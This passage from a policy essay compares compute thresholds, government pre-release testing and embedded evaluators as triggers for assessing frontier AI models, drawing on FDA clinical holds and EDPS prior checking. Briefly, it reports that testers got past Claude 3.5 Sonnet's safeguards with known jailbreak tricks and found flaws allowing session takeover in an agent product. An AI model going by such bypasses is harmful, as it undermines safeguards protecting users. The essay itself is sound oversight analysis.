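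Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but a lower threshold catches more harmless models, including small companies' specialised ones. The Commission can amend the European threshold, and a California agency must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions in the state's law. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities. California has no equivalent power, so the disclosure is a bigger problem for its law than for the EU's.

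Outsiders would have had trouble spotting the problem themselves, because computing power is easy for the developer to measure but hard for anyone else to check without access to its records. Nesov previously estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks the true figure might be about a quarter of that. An error of this size could lead a regulator that relied on public estimates to accuse a company of failing to report a model that was well below the threshold, or to overlook one that was above it.

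Many proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. The pseudonymous author backslashN warns that if frontier models need less computing power than negotiators assumed, a secret project could train one on a smaller, unmonitored cluster. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities require, and suspects that Anthropic's strongest models took more than 10^26 operations to train. The disclosure covers only "most" models, so it doesn't rule that out.

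The threshold does have one clear advantage over a test of ability. It takes effect while a company is still planning a model, before anyone can measure what the model can do. In the earlier example, a cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, so a developer has plenty of time to give notice. A computing threshold is therefore probably best used to trigger a low-cost early check, with other evidence used to decide which models need the full assessment.

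The results of the EU's system will take longer to appear because the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. Judging how well the trigger works would also require knowing how many providers argued that their large models were safe, how many smaller models the Commission designated itself, and what it did after each alert from the scientific panel. If the Commission never designates a model below the threshold, the threshold is in practice the only trigger.

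### Testing by governments and outside evaluators

Government testers can examine a model's abilities directly. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes began testing some frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. In November 2024 the American institute reported that publicly known tricks got past the built-in safeguards of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the cases it tried. In 2025 the American institute's successor found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

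Because the testing was voluntary, these findings provide little evidence about models that companies didn't submit. A developer could also hand over a model a few days before release, leaving testers time to find simple flaws but not to study a dangerous ability. An outside test works as an external trigger only if somebody other than the developer decides which models to test and when, and can act on the result.

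A trigger tied to release may also come too late. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released. The November model was markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If testing started only when a company planned a release, the November model would not yet have been tested, even though staff can use such a model for their own research.

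Anthropic has proposed giving outsiders earlier access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research the company's own models perform. Evaluators with that access could notice a model that nobody had put forward for assessment, which pre-release testers can't do. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a regulator would have no right to keep the evaluators there if Anthropic changed its mind.

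### Delay, trivial cases and expertise

Developers most often object that outside deciders cause delay. For most drug trials, the initial review takes at most 30 days, but a hold can last much longer. Hegde and co-authors analyzed 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drug trials from 2016 to 2021 and found that 29 were for toxicity. These took a median of 74 days to resolve. A delay that long is a serious setback for a company with one drug and limited cash, and patients with no other treatment may lose their chance to join a trial.

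Some of that delay is intended, though. If a drug appears to be poisoning people, the sponsor should stop and find out why, whether or not a regulator tells it to. The 39 cases are also a selective sample, because companies don't disclose every hold, and the disclosed ones may be more serious than the rest. A fair estimate of the rule's burden would count only the delay beyond the pause a careful sponsor would have made anyway.

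The Commission asked the EU institutions whether the EDPS, their data protection supervisor, gave advice in time. Two-thirds said that it always or mostly did, and the rest were neutral or said the advice came too late. The question covered all the supervisor's advice, not just prior consultations, and the institutions were judging their own regulator. If advice arrives after an institution has signed a contract for a new system, the institution will be reluctant to make changes and may decide not to ask next time.

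A fixed deadline can limit the delay, but the law must also set what happens if the regulator misses it. The FDA's 30-day rule lets the trial go ahead, which protects sponsors from a slow regulator, but a dangerous trial can then start because a busy reviewer didn't get to it. Blocking the trial until the regulator approves it would protect patients, but it would let the regulator hold up a trial indefinitely without explaining why.

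The evidence for the second objection, that outsiders waste their time on trivial cases, is strongest for prior checking. The EDPS spent years issuing opinions on recruitment and appraisal schemes. In 2017, it concluded in seven of its 65 formal opinions under the procedure (about 11%) that the case hadn't needed prior checking. Needless triggers in that strict sense were fairly rare. The EDPS wasted more time on cases that met the condition but taught it nothing new, which means the list was too broad.

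A regulator can deal with repetitive cases without handing the decision back to the developer. It could publish a standard set of safeguards for staff appraisals, require institutions to confirm that they meet it, and inspect a few of them each year. That would leave more time for unusual systems such as Europol's. Abolishing prior checking also freed up time, but it meant that the EDPS no longer automatically saw the risky cases among the routine ones.

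Whether outsiders know enough to decide is a harder question. Developers usually know more about their own project, but a regulator that sees every project in a field learns things that no single developer can. Lavoie, Fiorentino and colleagues read the FDA's letters to sponsors of cell and gene therapies whose applications it had put on hold, and found similar deficiencies across applications. A sponsor might have thought its problem was unusual when reviewers had seen it many times. *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, by Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues, describes how FDA staff have since looked for patterns in manufacturing problems across more than 1,000 applications from 2016 to 2021. A regulator can turn such patterns into guidance that helps later sponsors avoid the same mistakes.

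This advantage takes decades to build and depends on compulsory filing, because a regulator that sees only the cases developers choose to send learns mostly about cautious developers. AI regulators don't have it yet. A handful of companies make the most capable models, the relevant tests change every few months, and the people best able to run those tests often work for the developers. A government office with ten specialists could not check every judgment that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make about their models.

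A regulator wouldn't have to judge a model's risks itself to decide when an assessment should begin. Checking that a company has started a large training run, given thousands of staff access to a new model or missed a reporting date takes far less expertise than judging whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. The regulator could leave the harder judgment to outside evaluators whom it chooses and a common fund pays, as in Gujarat.
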